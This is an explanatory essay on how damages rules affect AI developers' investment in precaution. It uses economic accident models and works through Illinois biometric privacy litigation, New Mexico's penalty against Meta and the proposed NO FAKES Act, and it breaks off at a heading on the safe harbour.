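# How the Design of Damages Affects AI Developers' Investment in Precaution

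## How the prospect of damages changes spending on precaution

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another for a harm. Under tort law, which covers accidents and other wrongs between private parties, the victim of a car crash, a polluted well or a faulty medicine can collect damages from whoever caused the injury. Damages compensate the victim and also give anyone who might cause such a loss a financial reason to prevent it. Lawyers and economists have analysed this incentive systematically since the 1960s.

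AI developers now face claims for damages. Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over suicides that they attribute to chatbots, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that tort law will largely govern frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) until governments do more to regulate them before harm occurs. Courts and legislatures decide how large damages are, what a victim must prove and who has to pay, and each of these decisions affects how much developers spend on preventing harm.

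### The accident model

Economists usually start with a model of two parties, an injurer and a victim. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) sets out the simplest form, in which only the injurer can affect the risk, as when an aeroplane crashes into a building. Here the injurer is an AI developer. Precaution is anything the developer spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. Expected liability is the damages it would pay after a harm, multiplied by the probability of having to pay them, so a 10% chance of paying $100,000 counts as a cost of $10,000.

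The developer chooses the level of precaution that minimises its own cost, which is its spending on precaution plus its expected liability. The social goal is to minimise spending on precaution plus expected harm, which Shavell calls total social cost. If x is the spending on precaution, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending and h is the size of the harm, the socially best x minimises x + p(x)h. A developer will choose that x if its expected liability equals p(x)h.

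Suppose a developer's system could cause $100 million in harm, and the developer can spend nothing, $2 million, $4 million or $6 million a year on precaution. All money figures in the table are in millions of dollars a year.

| Precaution | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Total social cost | Developer's cost under negligence (standard of $4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
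| 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 2% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1% | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The best choice is to spend $4 million on precaution. The first $2 million reduces expected harm by $5 million and the next $2 million reduces it by $3 million, so both are worth spending. The last $2 million would halve the remaining probability of harm, but that would reduce expected harm by only $1 million. Because precaution costs money, the best level of it still leaves a 2% chance every year of a $100 million harm, which some readers will find uncomfortable.

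Without liability, the developer spends nothing on precaution because the harm falls on someone else. Total social cost is then $10 million instead of $6 million.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, an injurer is liable for the harm it causes, however much care it took. The developer pays the $100 million whenever the harm happens, so its own costs equal the total social cost in the table. It therefore spends $4 million on precaution, the amount that minimizes its costs.

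Under a negligence rule, a party is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose a court sets the required level (due care) at $4 million. A developer that spends less pays for any harm and faces the same costs as before. One that spends $4 million pays only for the precaution, and spending more gives it no further protection from suit, so the developer again spends $4 million. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of this reasoning in a 1947 case about a barge. Under his formula, a party is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of loss multiplied by the size of the loss. Applied to each step in the table, the formula makes it negligent to stop at $2 million, since another $2 million would have saved $3 million, and reasonable to stop at $4 million.

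So both rules produce the same level of precaution, a result the economist John Brown first proved in 1973. They differ in who bears the remaining harm. Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages, so if the harm occurs, which has a 2% chance each year, the victims bear the $100 million loss.

The two rules also require a court to know different things. Under strict liability, the court has to measure only the harm. Under negligence, it has to know how much care the developer took and how much it should have taken, which requires all the figures in the table. An error in the standard of care can change what the developer spends. If a court treats $2 million as reasonable because everyone in the industry spends that much, the developer will spend $2 million and total social cost will be $7 million. A standard can also be too strict to be effective. If the court required $8 million,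 the developer would do better to spend $4 million and bear $2 million of expected liability for negligence. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) adds that when a court measures care imprecisely, injurers may take more than due care to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability partly because of this difficulty. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so a court that asks what a reasonable developer would have done can only look to established practice. Under negligence, a developer that already meets established practice gains nothing from inventing a better safeguard, whereas under strict liability it gains whatever the safeguard saves in damages.

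#### How much risky activity there is

In theory, strict liability and negligence differ most in how they affect the amount of a risky activity, rather than the care taken in doing it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) introduced this distinction. For a driver, care is slowing down for bends and activity is the number of miles driven. For an AI developer, activity might be how many models it trains or how many products it builds on them.

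Suppose the developer could launch three products, each with the risk in the table, that would earn $20 million, $10 million and $5 million a year before the costs of precaution and liability. Under strict liability each launch costs $6 million ($4 million of precaution and $2 million of expected damages), so the developer launches only the first two. Under negligence each launch costs only the $4 million of precaution, so the developer also launches the third, which earns $5 million but costs society $6 million. This error grows with the risk that remains after reasonable care, so it is small for mowing a lawn and much larger for blasting with explosives.

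A court could in principle find the third launch itself negligent. Courts seldom do this because, Shavell argues, they would have to judge how valuable the activity was, which is usually harder than judging whether someone did it carefully.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence on the ground that developers cannot collect some of the benefits their products create. If the third product also brings $3 million a year of benefit to people who never pay for it, it is worth $8 million to society and costs $6 million, so strict liability blocks a product worth having. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, while the developer still pays for the harm. This fixes the example in theory, but the government would need to know that the benefit is worth about $3 million, which is much the same knowledge that courts lack when they try to judge levels of activity.

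#### Which rule applies to AI

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Manufacturers of defective products face strict products liability, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how strict products liability has moved toward negligence for design and warning defects, where the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. The paper regards fully strict liability, which still applies to manufacturing defects, as a viable path for AI.

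Strict liability also covers what American courts call abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of using dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone's hand, however carefully he kept it. Weil would extend the category to frontier AI. Courts generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, rejects the second condition. That condition could matter a good deal for AI, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, but letting the public chat with one is common.

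### What a developer can do, and what a court can see

Precaution in AI development begins before release. Ramakrishnan describes evaluations, which test what a model can do and how often it tends to behave dangerously, and safety fine-tuning, which trains the model further to make dangerous behaviour rarer. The developer then chooses how to release the model. It can keep the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use, check users' age or profession, correct faults and suspend accounts. It can publish the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which lets outside researchers study the model more closely but permanently removes all of those powers. Or it can give access in stages, as Anthropic did when it offered a powerful recent model to custodians of critical infrastructure before wider release. Protecting the weights from theft and taking care when using a model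 inside the company are also precautions.

Some precautions cost money directly. Many of the others reduce the developer's income, such as postponing a launch or withholding a feature that customers would have bought. Both kinds of cost count as precaution in the table.

Courts can assess some of this work more easily than the rest. *Operational Agency* (2026) lists evidence that could show whether a developer took reasonable care: system logs, risk assessments, how robust the safeguards are, provisions for human oversight, and the constraints chosen in training. The timing of safety work is also useful evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege in their suit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before a competitor. If that happened, schedules and internal messages could prove it.

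It is much harder for a court to establish how hard the testers looked, whether anyone followed up an odd result, or which test a more curious team would have thought of. Shavell compares such precautions to a driver's glances in the rear-view mirror. No court can count the glances, so they cannot form part of due care, and a driver concerned only with negligence liability would have no reason to make them. Under strict liability, the injurer has a reason to take every useful precaution, visible or not, because each one reduces the damages it can expect to pay. A large part of AI developers' precaution may be invisible to courts. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI laboratories disclose too little about testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their safety claims or to establish liability after a harm.

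Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse. The effect should be stronger under negligence, where an internal report of a danger helps the victim prove fault. But a victim who must prove fault also has a reason to uncover and publicise what the company knew, and Ramakrishnan cites studies in which the threat to a company's reputation deterred it more than the financial cost did. He proposes a middle course in which a jury could infer negligence from the malfunction alone when a model malfunctions egregiously, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide.

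### Three kinds of damages

Compensatory damages are set to equal the victim's loss. In the example they are $100 million, which leads the developer to spend $4 million on precaution under strict liability. If courts awarded only $50 million for the same harm, the developer would minimize its costs by spending $2 million. If they awarded $300 million every time, it would do so by spending $6 million. Either error would raise total social cost to $7 million.

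Low awards are less likely to reduce precaution under a negligence rule. If due care costs $4 million and damages are $50 million, taking due care is cheaper for the developer than its best negligent alternative, which would cost $4.5 million. Negligence becomes cheaper only if damages fall below $40 million, and the developer then spends nothing on precaution.

Statutory damages are a sum or range fixed by law and payable without proof of the actual loss. A 2026 Florida bill, for example, proposed letting minors and their guardians sue the operators of companion chatbots for up to $10,000 per violation. The economic reason for such sums is that many people with a good claim would otherwise lose money by suing. In one of Shavell's illustrations, a victim loses $100 but does not sue because a lawsuit would cost him $200. Knowing this, the injurer omits a $1 precaution that would cut the probability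 of harm from 100% to 1%, and society bears a cost of $100. If the victim were certain to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and society's expected cost, including the rare lawsuit, would be $4. A fixed award of, say, $1,000 makes the threat of a lawsuit believable.

The prospect of damages may also lead victims to bring suits that deter nothing, since victims ignore the costs they impose on courts and defendants. Shavell reports estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

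Punitive damages are paid on top of compensation to punish and deter. A 2025 Michigan bill would have let minors harmed by companion chatbots recover them. The economic argument for punitive damages rests on the damages multiplier, which is the ratio of damages to harm. In theory, the multiplier equals one divided by the probability of being held liable.

### Identity misuse and rare, large harm

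Much of the experience with damages against technology companies comes from identity misuse, which is the use of a person's face, voice, likeness, biometric data or personal data without permission. Examples include cloning a singer's voice and copying strangers' photographs into a face-recognition database. People who study frontier AI worry most about other kinds of harm, such as someone using a model to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid or release an engineered disease.

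The two differ in how often harm occurs. Suppose a developer's product causes 10,000 cases of identity misuse a year, each with a loss of $1,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year, the same as in the first row of the table. If the victims sue, this developer faces a bill of about $10 million every year and can see it fall as its safeguards improve. The developer in the table, spending nothing on precaution, still has a 35% chance of going ten years without causing any harm, and could easily conclude that its product is safe when it has only been lucky.

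The size of the harm also matters because it can exceed what a company can pay. A company can usually pay 10,000 claims of $1,000 each, but Ramakrishnan points out that some misuses of general-purpose models could do enough harm to bankrupt even the richest developers.

Whether harm can be traced to a developer is less clear-cut. A person who finds her face in a fake video knows she has been wronged but may not know whose software made it, and someone whose photograph is in a private database may never learn it is there. A large attack attracts investigators, but they may find that a criminal used several tools from several suppliers. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause, so the prospect of damages gives a developer no reason to reduce the risk if it expects the probability that it caused the harm always to be below 50%. Weil expects AI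 harms to be easier to trace to particular systems and companies than climate damage is to particular emissions.

Victims of both kinds of harm are often strangers to the developer. Even without lawsuits, drivers take care to protect themselves, and companies have a reason to make their products safer because customers who understand a product's dangers will pay less for it. A bystander whose face appears in a fake image, or whose hospital loses power, puts no such pressure on a developer, so precaution depends more on damages. Ordinary negligence law gives the person in the fake image less protection than the person in the hospital. As an analysis in Lawfare explains, everyone owes a general duty to avoid injuring other people's bodies and property, but the duties that protect reputation and feelings are narrower.

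### Where the incentive fails

In theory, liability produces the right level of precaution under ideal conditions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these conditions: rational and fully informed parties, no insurance, no market failures, and courts that work as intended. Trout identifies many departures from them in frontier AI, including a race for market share and overconfident founders. Three departures concern the damages themselves.

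Injurers can escape suit because victims do not notice the harm, cannot trace it or cannot afford to litigate, and expected liability then falls below expected harm. Injurers can also be judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the full damages because the harm exceeds their assets and insurance, so they pay nothing extra for harm beyond that limit. Finally, insurers can cover losses without charging careless developers more than careful ones. This produces moral hazard, where developers take less care because someone else bears the loss.

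## Illinois's biometric privacy law and the counting of violations

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act took effect in October 2008 and covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of a person's face, hand or eye. Nobody can replace a stolen fingerprint the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. The legislature's findings, in Justia's *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2022), mention finger-scan technology that companies were then testing in grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. No other state's biometric law has produced as much litigation, according to Recording Law's *Illinois Data Privacy Laws* (2026), so Illinois is a good place to look for the effects of statutory damages on companies that handle biometric data.

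Under the Act, a private company that wants someone's biometric data must state in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and must obtain the person's written consent. It must also store the data with reasonable care and publish a schedule for destroying it. It may not sell the data, and in most cases it needs consent to share it. People can sue to enforce these duties without waiting for a regulator. Under the damages section, which FindLaw reproduces, a person who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees.

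The Act left some doubt about whether a person who had lost nothing could sue. Six Flags, an amusement park company, had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass, and his mother sued because nobody had told her what the company would do with it. She did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the print. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a violation alone was enough to sue. The court reasoned partly that compliance costs a business little compared with the harm that could follow a violation, and that the threat of damages should make companies comply before that harm happens.

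### Why a fixed sum can deter, and when it overshoots

Suppose a shop runs face recognition on 10,000 customers without asking them, and the average customer loses $50, mostly from the small chance that someone steals the data. The shop could prevent this $500,000 in total harm by spending $100,000 to ask for consent and delete each scan after a day, which would be worth doing. But hardly anyone would sue over $50, so the shop wouldn't spend the money.

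If the law instead awards $1,000 and 5% of the customers sue and win, the shop pays $500,000, which equals the harm. The $1,000 award is 20 times the harm to each customer, which is the right damages multiplier when victims collect for one violation in 20.

Class actions raise that share. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and their lawyers usually pay the costs in return for part of the proceeds. If a class action covers all 10,000 customers, the shop owes $10 million, or 20 times the harm. The fixed sum and the class action both address the same problem, so a legislature that provides both may correct for it twice.

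A shop that can be sure of complying will spend the $100,000 with or without the excess, but the excess matters to a shop that could break the law by accident. Suppose face recognition brings in $1 million and there is a 20% chance that a court will later find the consent form defective. The system is worth having because the expected harm is $100,000, but the shop will switch it off because its expected liability is $2 million.

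### Counting scans in *Cothron v. White Castle*

Both calculations assume one violation per person. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for White Castle, a hamburger chain, and had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. She alleged that White Castle did not obtain her consent until 2018, ten years after the Act took effect. A worker who scans a finger twice a day for 250 working days a year makes 500 scans a year. For negligent violations, that worker can claim $1,000 if violations are counted per person, but $500,000 for one year if they are counted per scan, or $2.5 million over the five years that Illinois allows for bringing suit.

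In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided, by four votes to three, that each scan counts as a separate violation. The majority reasoned from the Act's wording that a company collects a fingerprint every time it scans one. White Castle had estimated that this reading would expose it to more than $17 billion, a figure that SGR's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) repeats. Counting each of the roughly 9,500 workers once at $1,000 would have produced about $9.5 million, so counting scans instead of workers multiplied the estimated liability by about 1,800.

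The harm does not grow with each scan as the damages do, because the first scan creates a record that a thief could steal, and a second scan of the same finger adds very little to the danger. The dissenting justices also pointed out that a worker who understood the rule would have a reason to delay suing while the damages mounted. Counting each person only once does weaken the incentive to stop, since a company that has already scanned its whole workforce could keep scanning the same people without adding to the count. But other pressures would remain. The company would owe damages for new employees, it would risk paying $5,000 per person instead of $1,000 if it continued knowingly, and a court could order it to stop.

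White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or close to $1,000 a worker, far less than $17 billion. The majority had described damages under the Act as discretionary, which left judges free to award less than the full amount. In the first case to reach a jury, in 2022, jurors found that the railway BNSF had violated the Act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver it had fingerprinted, and the judge awarded $228 million, or $5,000 per violation. The judge later set that amount aside because damages were discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or about $1,600 a driver.

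The largest figures therefore worked mainly as threats in negotiation. *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm whose commentary favours defendants, refers to plaintiffs who "seek or threaten" damages for every scan. Such a threat can still change a company's behaviour if the company believes it. But a company that looks at what others have paid would expect to pay closer to $1,000 or $2,000 a person, and would choose its precautions on that basis.

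### The 2024 amendment and older claims

The *Cothron* majority had asked the legislature to reconsider the policy. In August 2024, Illinois amended the Act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation. That person can have "at most, one recovery", as quoted in JD Supra's *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses*. The worker with 500 scans can now claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the company was reckless. Benesch's *Illinois Amends Biometric Information Privacy Act to Reign in Liquidated Damages* (2024) explains that the amendment also allowed electronic signatures, which made consent easier to obtain.

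The legislature did not specify whether the cap covered pending lawsuits, and federal trial judges disagreed at first. One judge thought the cap consistent with the original Act, while the court in *Schwartz v. Supply Network* refused to rely on the public statements of a few legislators (McGuireWoods, 2024). Most judges then followed *Schwartz*, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*.

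The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, reversed three of these decisions on April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad*. Under Illinois law, an amendment usually applies to pending cases if it changes procedure or remedies, but not if it changes people's duties. Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026) explains that the court treated the cap as procedural because it limited damages without changing the conduct that creates liability. At the February hearing, one judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", as quoted in Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. The ruling is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that the state's appellate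 courts had not yet addressed the question, so they could still disagree.

A cap on old claims can weaken future precautions by leading companies to expect that, if liability grows enough to threaten a whole industry, the legislature may reduce it and the courts may apply the reduction to past conduct. A company that puts the chance of such a reduction at one half would expect a $500,000 claim to cost it about $250,000, before allowing for the chance of winning the case. The cap came too late to change the precautions companies took years ago. Few companies installing fingerprint clocks in 2010 can have expected to pay for each scan, so the liability that the cap removed had probably added little to their incentive at the time.

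### What companies did in response

Facebook introduced a feature in 2010 that recognised faces in users' photographs and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015. The company first offered $550 million, which the judge thought too little, and in 2021 the court approved a settlement of $650 million. About seven million people were eligible, so Facebook paid less than $100 for each of them, although the roughly 1.6 million who filed claims received nearly $400 each. At $1,000 a person, Facebook would have owed about $7 billion. Google agreed in 2022 to pay $100 million over how Google Photos grouped faces, and TikTok settled a wider privacy case for $92 million.

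In November 2021, nine months after the court approved its settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down face recognition and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. The timing is consistent with the Illinois damages having caused the shutdown, which would mean that a law covering about 4% of Americans changed a product worldwide. But Facebook also had other reasons to stop using face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer regulator, had restricted its use of the technology in 2019 as part of a $5 billion settlement, and European regulators had objected to the tagging feature years earlier. The company cited public concern and the lack of clear rules.

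Other companies withdrew features only where the law applied. In 2018 Google did not offer Illinois users a popular tool that matched their selfies to faces in museum paintings. Sony does not sell its robot dog, which recognises its owners' faces, in the state. Withdrawing a feature prevents its harm, but is the right choice only if the feature is worth less than that harm. Companies facing damages of 20 times the harm will withdraw some features that are worth keeping. Face recognition can also protect people from identity misuse. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, began using it to find fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces, but left Illinois and Texas out of the planned launch.

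Many employers chose the cheaper response of adding a consent form. The form brings the employer into compliance with the Act and gives workers information they did not have before. But it does not make a stored fingerprint harder to steal, and a worker who must sign it to keep a job has little choice. The Act penalises collection without consent far more often than careless storage, because a missing signature is easy to prove for thousands of people at once.

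Some designs reduce both the danger and the liability, which is the kind of precaution that, in economic theory, damages are meant to encourage. A phone that stores its owner's face template only on the device leaves no central database for a thief to copy. An Illinois appeals court held in 2022 that Apple did not possess or collect biometric data that stayed on its customers' own phones, so this safer design also let Apple avoid the Act's duties.

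It is hard to judge how common this is from settlements and withdrawn products. A good test would compare similar employers in Illinois and Indiana, before and after *Rosenbach* made claims easier to bring, and measure how long they kept biometric data, where they stored it and how often thieves obtained it. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure because it rises when lawyers find old violations as well as when companies commit new ones.

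### New Mexico's $25 billion penalty

In October 2026 a much larger case raised the same question of what to count as a violation. New Mexico had sued Meta in 2021 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz on Facebook gathered data from about 87 million profiles and a political consultancy used it to target advertisements. The suit concerned Facebook's public statements about how it handled data, misinformation and hate speech. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, and the money goes to the state.

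Jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). They could then count a separate violation for every New Mexican a statement could reasonably be expected to reach. The state did not have to show that anyone had read or relied on a statement (EconoTimes, 2026, *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct*). The total was 43,899,725 violations in a state of 2.1 million people.

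Judge Francis Mathew calculated a maximum penalty of nearly $219.5 billion and reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation (Hendricks, 2026, *No corporation is too powerful*). The table applies the maximum of $5,000 per violation to other things a court might have counted. Hendricks gives the number of people whose data reached an app linked to misuse, and Knauth and Novak Jones give the numbers of residents and users.

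| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Each New Mexican whose data reached an app linked to misuse | at least 1.1 million | $5.5 billion |
| Each active Facebook user in the state | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
| Each resident | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Each statement, for each resident it could be expected to reach | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

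Under a cap like the one Illinois adopted in 2024, which allows one recovery per person, Meta could have owed at most $10.5 billion, less than half the judge's reduced figure. The size of a penalty depends heavily on how many violations are counted. In an earlier case, in March 2026, a different New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the same Act over child safety and counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a penalty of $375 million, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The count in the Cambridge Analytica case was 585 times as high.

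The $219.5 billion ceiling barely limited the penalty, so the amount depended on the judge's discretion. The state asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta argued for between $345 million and $3.45 billion, according to Law360's *Judge Should Penalize Meta $40B In Latest Trial, NM Argues*. The top of Meta's own range was ten times the bottom. A company deciding how much to spend on precaution needs a rough idea of what a violation will cost, and nobody could have worked out $25 billion from the statute.

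#### Whether the size fits the harm

ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that the state's lawyers argued Meta would change its conduct only if the penalty affected its share price. In economic theory, a smaller penalty can be enough, because a company benefits from any safeguard that saves more in expected liability than it costs, whether or not investors notice. Meta's shares were up 2% after the ruling, but this is weak evidence about deterrence, since the company was due to report its earnings that afternoon and investors already knew that the state wanted a larger sum.

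A better test compares the penalty with the harm divided by the probability of having to pay for it. If a company that misleads the public this way has a one in ten chance of paying, $25 billion is the right penalty for a harm of $2.5 billion. A harm of that size would be about $1,200 for every resident of New Mexico, including those who have never had a Facebook account. Meta's lawyer said the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or suffered harm from them. Eric Goldman, a law professor whom Knauth and Novak Jones interviewed, doubted that Meta was responsible for so much financial harm and thought the calculation counted the same people many times.

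The probability of paying such a sum was low because almost every other state settled. According to Hendricks, Meta paid $459 million to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each. (The ABC News article puts the settlement at $18 billion, which may include a $17 billion settlement Meta reached with states in August over teenagers' mental health.) The amount for much the same conduct therefore ranged from an average of less than $10 million to $25 billion, depending mostly on whether a state was willing to go to trial.

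The penalty was also for what Facebook had said rather than for how it had handled the data. Hendricks reports that the judge found the company continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. A company in that position can avoid liability by improving its practices until the promises are true or by no longer making promises, which is far cheaper but does not protect anyone's data. AI developers publish a good deal about their safety practices, and a penalty multiplied by the number of people who saw each statement would give them a reason to publish less.

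Meta warned the court that a massive penalty would make legitimate businesses "flee New Mexico in droves", according to MediaPost's *Meta Blasts New Mexico Request For $40 Billion Fine* (2026). Illinois's experience suggests a more limited effect, since Facebook and Google kept operating there and companies withheld particular features.

#### The appeal and the limits on adding up penalties

Meta has indicated that it will appeal. Peter Ormerod, another law professor whom Knauth and Novak Jones interviewed, thinks the count is the weakest part of the judgment because it includes people who may never have seen a misleading statement. If the higher court counted only people who had seen one, the state would need evidence of who saw the statements, and that evidence may no longer exist.

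Meta can also rely on the US Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a statutory penalty violates due process if it is wholly out of proportion to the offence and obviously unreasonable, but it upheld a $75 penalty against a railway that had overcharged passengers by 66 cents. This test is harder to apply when a court adds up many penalties that are each reasonable on their own. In 2022, a federal appeals court considered such a total in *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, where a marketing company owed $925 million for 1.85 million illegal automated calls at $500 each. The judges held that the total could be unconstitutional even though $500 for one call was not, and sent the case back for a lower court to examine the sum.

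This limit is separate from the better-known one on punitive damages, and it is vague because a court must weigh the total against the offence without a fixed ratio. Unlike a company paying private victims under the Illinois Act, Meta can also invoke the ban on excessive fines, because New Mexico's penalty goes to the government. Daryl Lim, also a law professor, told Knauth and Novak Jones that a court would not necessarily overturn the penalty for its size alone, since the legislature had authorised a sum for each wilful violation.

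### What a ten-year delay does to deterrence

The misleading statements were made from 2010 to 2021, and the judgment came in October 2026. The Illinois case against Facebook was no quicker. Users received their first payments in 2022 for a feature that dated from 2010. A company would rather pay a dollar in ten years than today, because it can invest the dollar in the meantime. If its investments earn 10% a year, a $25 billion penalty paid ten years after the conduct is equivalent to about $9.6 billion paid at the time of the conduct.

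Delay can greatly weaken the incentive to take precautions. The developer in the earlier example faces a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm and should spend $4 million a year on precaution. If it pays the $100 million ten years late, the damages are worth only $38.6 million when it decides what to spend. Spending nothing on precaution then costs it $3.86 million in expected liability. Including expected liability, spending $2 million on precaution costs $3.93 million in total, and spending $4 million costs $4.77 million. The developer's cheapest choice is to spend nothing, even though it is certain to pay in full for any harm it causes. A start-up with more profitable uses for its money would discount the damages more steeply, and at 25% a year they would be worth less than $11 million.

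Courts can remove the discount by charging interest from the date of the harm. In this example the developer would have to pay about $259 million after ten years. New Mexico charges Meta 15% a year, but only from the date of the judgment. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, expects an appeal to take three or four years, according to Hendricks. After four years of simple interest, Meta would owe $40 billion, worth about $27 billion in 2026 at a 10% discount rate. If Meta lost a long appeal, it would therefore pay more than if it had paid at once. The discount comes entirely from the years before the judgment.

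Interest cannot do much about executive turnover. Sheryl Sandberg, who made some of the statements as Facebook's chief operating officer, has since left. Executives who expect to leave before a penalty arrives have less reason to care about it than the company's long-term shareholders. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, adds that a product can spread around the world long before a court decides whether its safeguards were adequate. This delay matters more for AI than it did for Facebook because developers replace their models within months, so a court may be judging a system that nobody has used for years.

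Delay can also help plaintiffs. Olson expects records of internal warnings, tests and product decisions to shape future verdicts against AI companies, and such records often take years to come out. If waiting raised the probability of liability from 20% to 50%, it would roughly cancel the effect of discounting damages over ten years at 10% a year. This would affect precaution only if the developer foresaw it when deciding how much to spend, and the developer might respond by keeping fewer records instead.

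## The NO FAKES Act: damages that depend on role and good faith

The Illinois law sets the same damages per violation for every negligent company. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before Congress, would set different damages for users, companies and online services, and far lower damages for a service that had tried to follow a list of required steps. The bill would give each person a federal right to control digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of a recognisable person's voice or appearance. People could license the right but not sell it during their lifetime, and their heirs would hold it for at least ten years after their death.

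Two earlier versions of the bill failed, in 2024 and 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved this one by a unanimous voice vote on June 18, 2026, although three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, according to Music Business Worldwide's *NO FAKES*. One of them, Ted Cruz, stopped the bill on September 30, when its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by a procedure that any single senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz worried about the bill's effect on satire, including the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. The House version had not cleared committee by June. We can therefore only predict the bill's effects, but its wording is detailed enough to work out many of the incentives it would create.

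### Who would pay how much

The bill covers both making an unauthorised replica available to the public and offering a product built to make such replicas. Making a replica and keeping it private is not a violation.

| Who is liable | For a published replica | For a product built to make replicas |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
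| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

Instead of the fixed sums, a victim can claim actual losses plus the violator's profits if that total is higher. A court can also award punitive damages against someone who knowingly broke the law, and a victim who wins recovers legal fees. The bill does not let judges award less than the fixed sums, whereas Illinois judges may reduce damages under the state's biometric privacy law.

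The counting problem also arises in the top tier. A service reaches the $750,000 limit after 150 displays or copies, so if each viewing counts as a display, it owes as much for a clip with 150 views as for one with 15 million. For a replica shown fewer than five times, a careless service would owe less than the $25,000 that a conscientious one owes.

#### Products built to make replicas

A product falls into the second column if its main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people, if it has little other commercial use, or if the company promotes it for that purpose. An app that sells imitations of 50 named singers would qualify. An app that clones any voice a customer uploads is a less clear case, since the company has not singled anyone out.

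The company behind the singer app would owe only $25,000 per product. The bill's definition of an online service leaves out websites and apps whose main function is to offer such a product, so the $750,000 tier does not apply to them. If each of the 50 singers could collect $25,000 for the app, the company would owe $1.25 million, which a popular app might earn in a few months. The right to claim profits would then matter more than the fixed sum. The company could also owe $25,000 for each replica its customers publish, because the bill does not protect toolmakers from liability for their customers' replicas if the tool was built to make them.

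An app store that ignored complaints about the same app could owe $750,000, 30 times as much as the company that made it. But app stores, search engines and web hosts count as online services only if they have registered an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. An unregistered store would owe at most $25,000 in fixed damages, the same as the company, and nothing if it removed the app promptly once it knew what the app was. Registration brings its own protections, but a store that doubts its ability to handle complaints might be safer without it. Sites that mainly show user uploads count as online services whether or not they register.

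### What the safe harbour rewards

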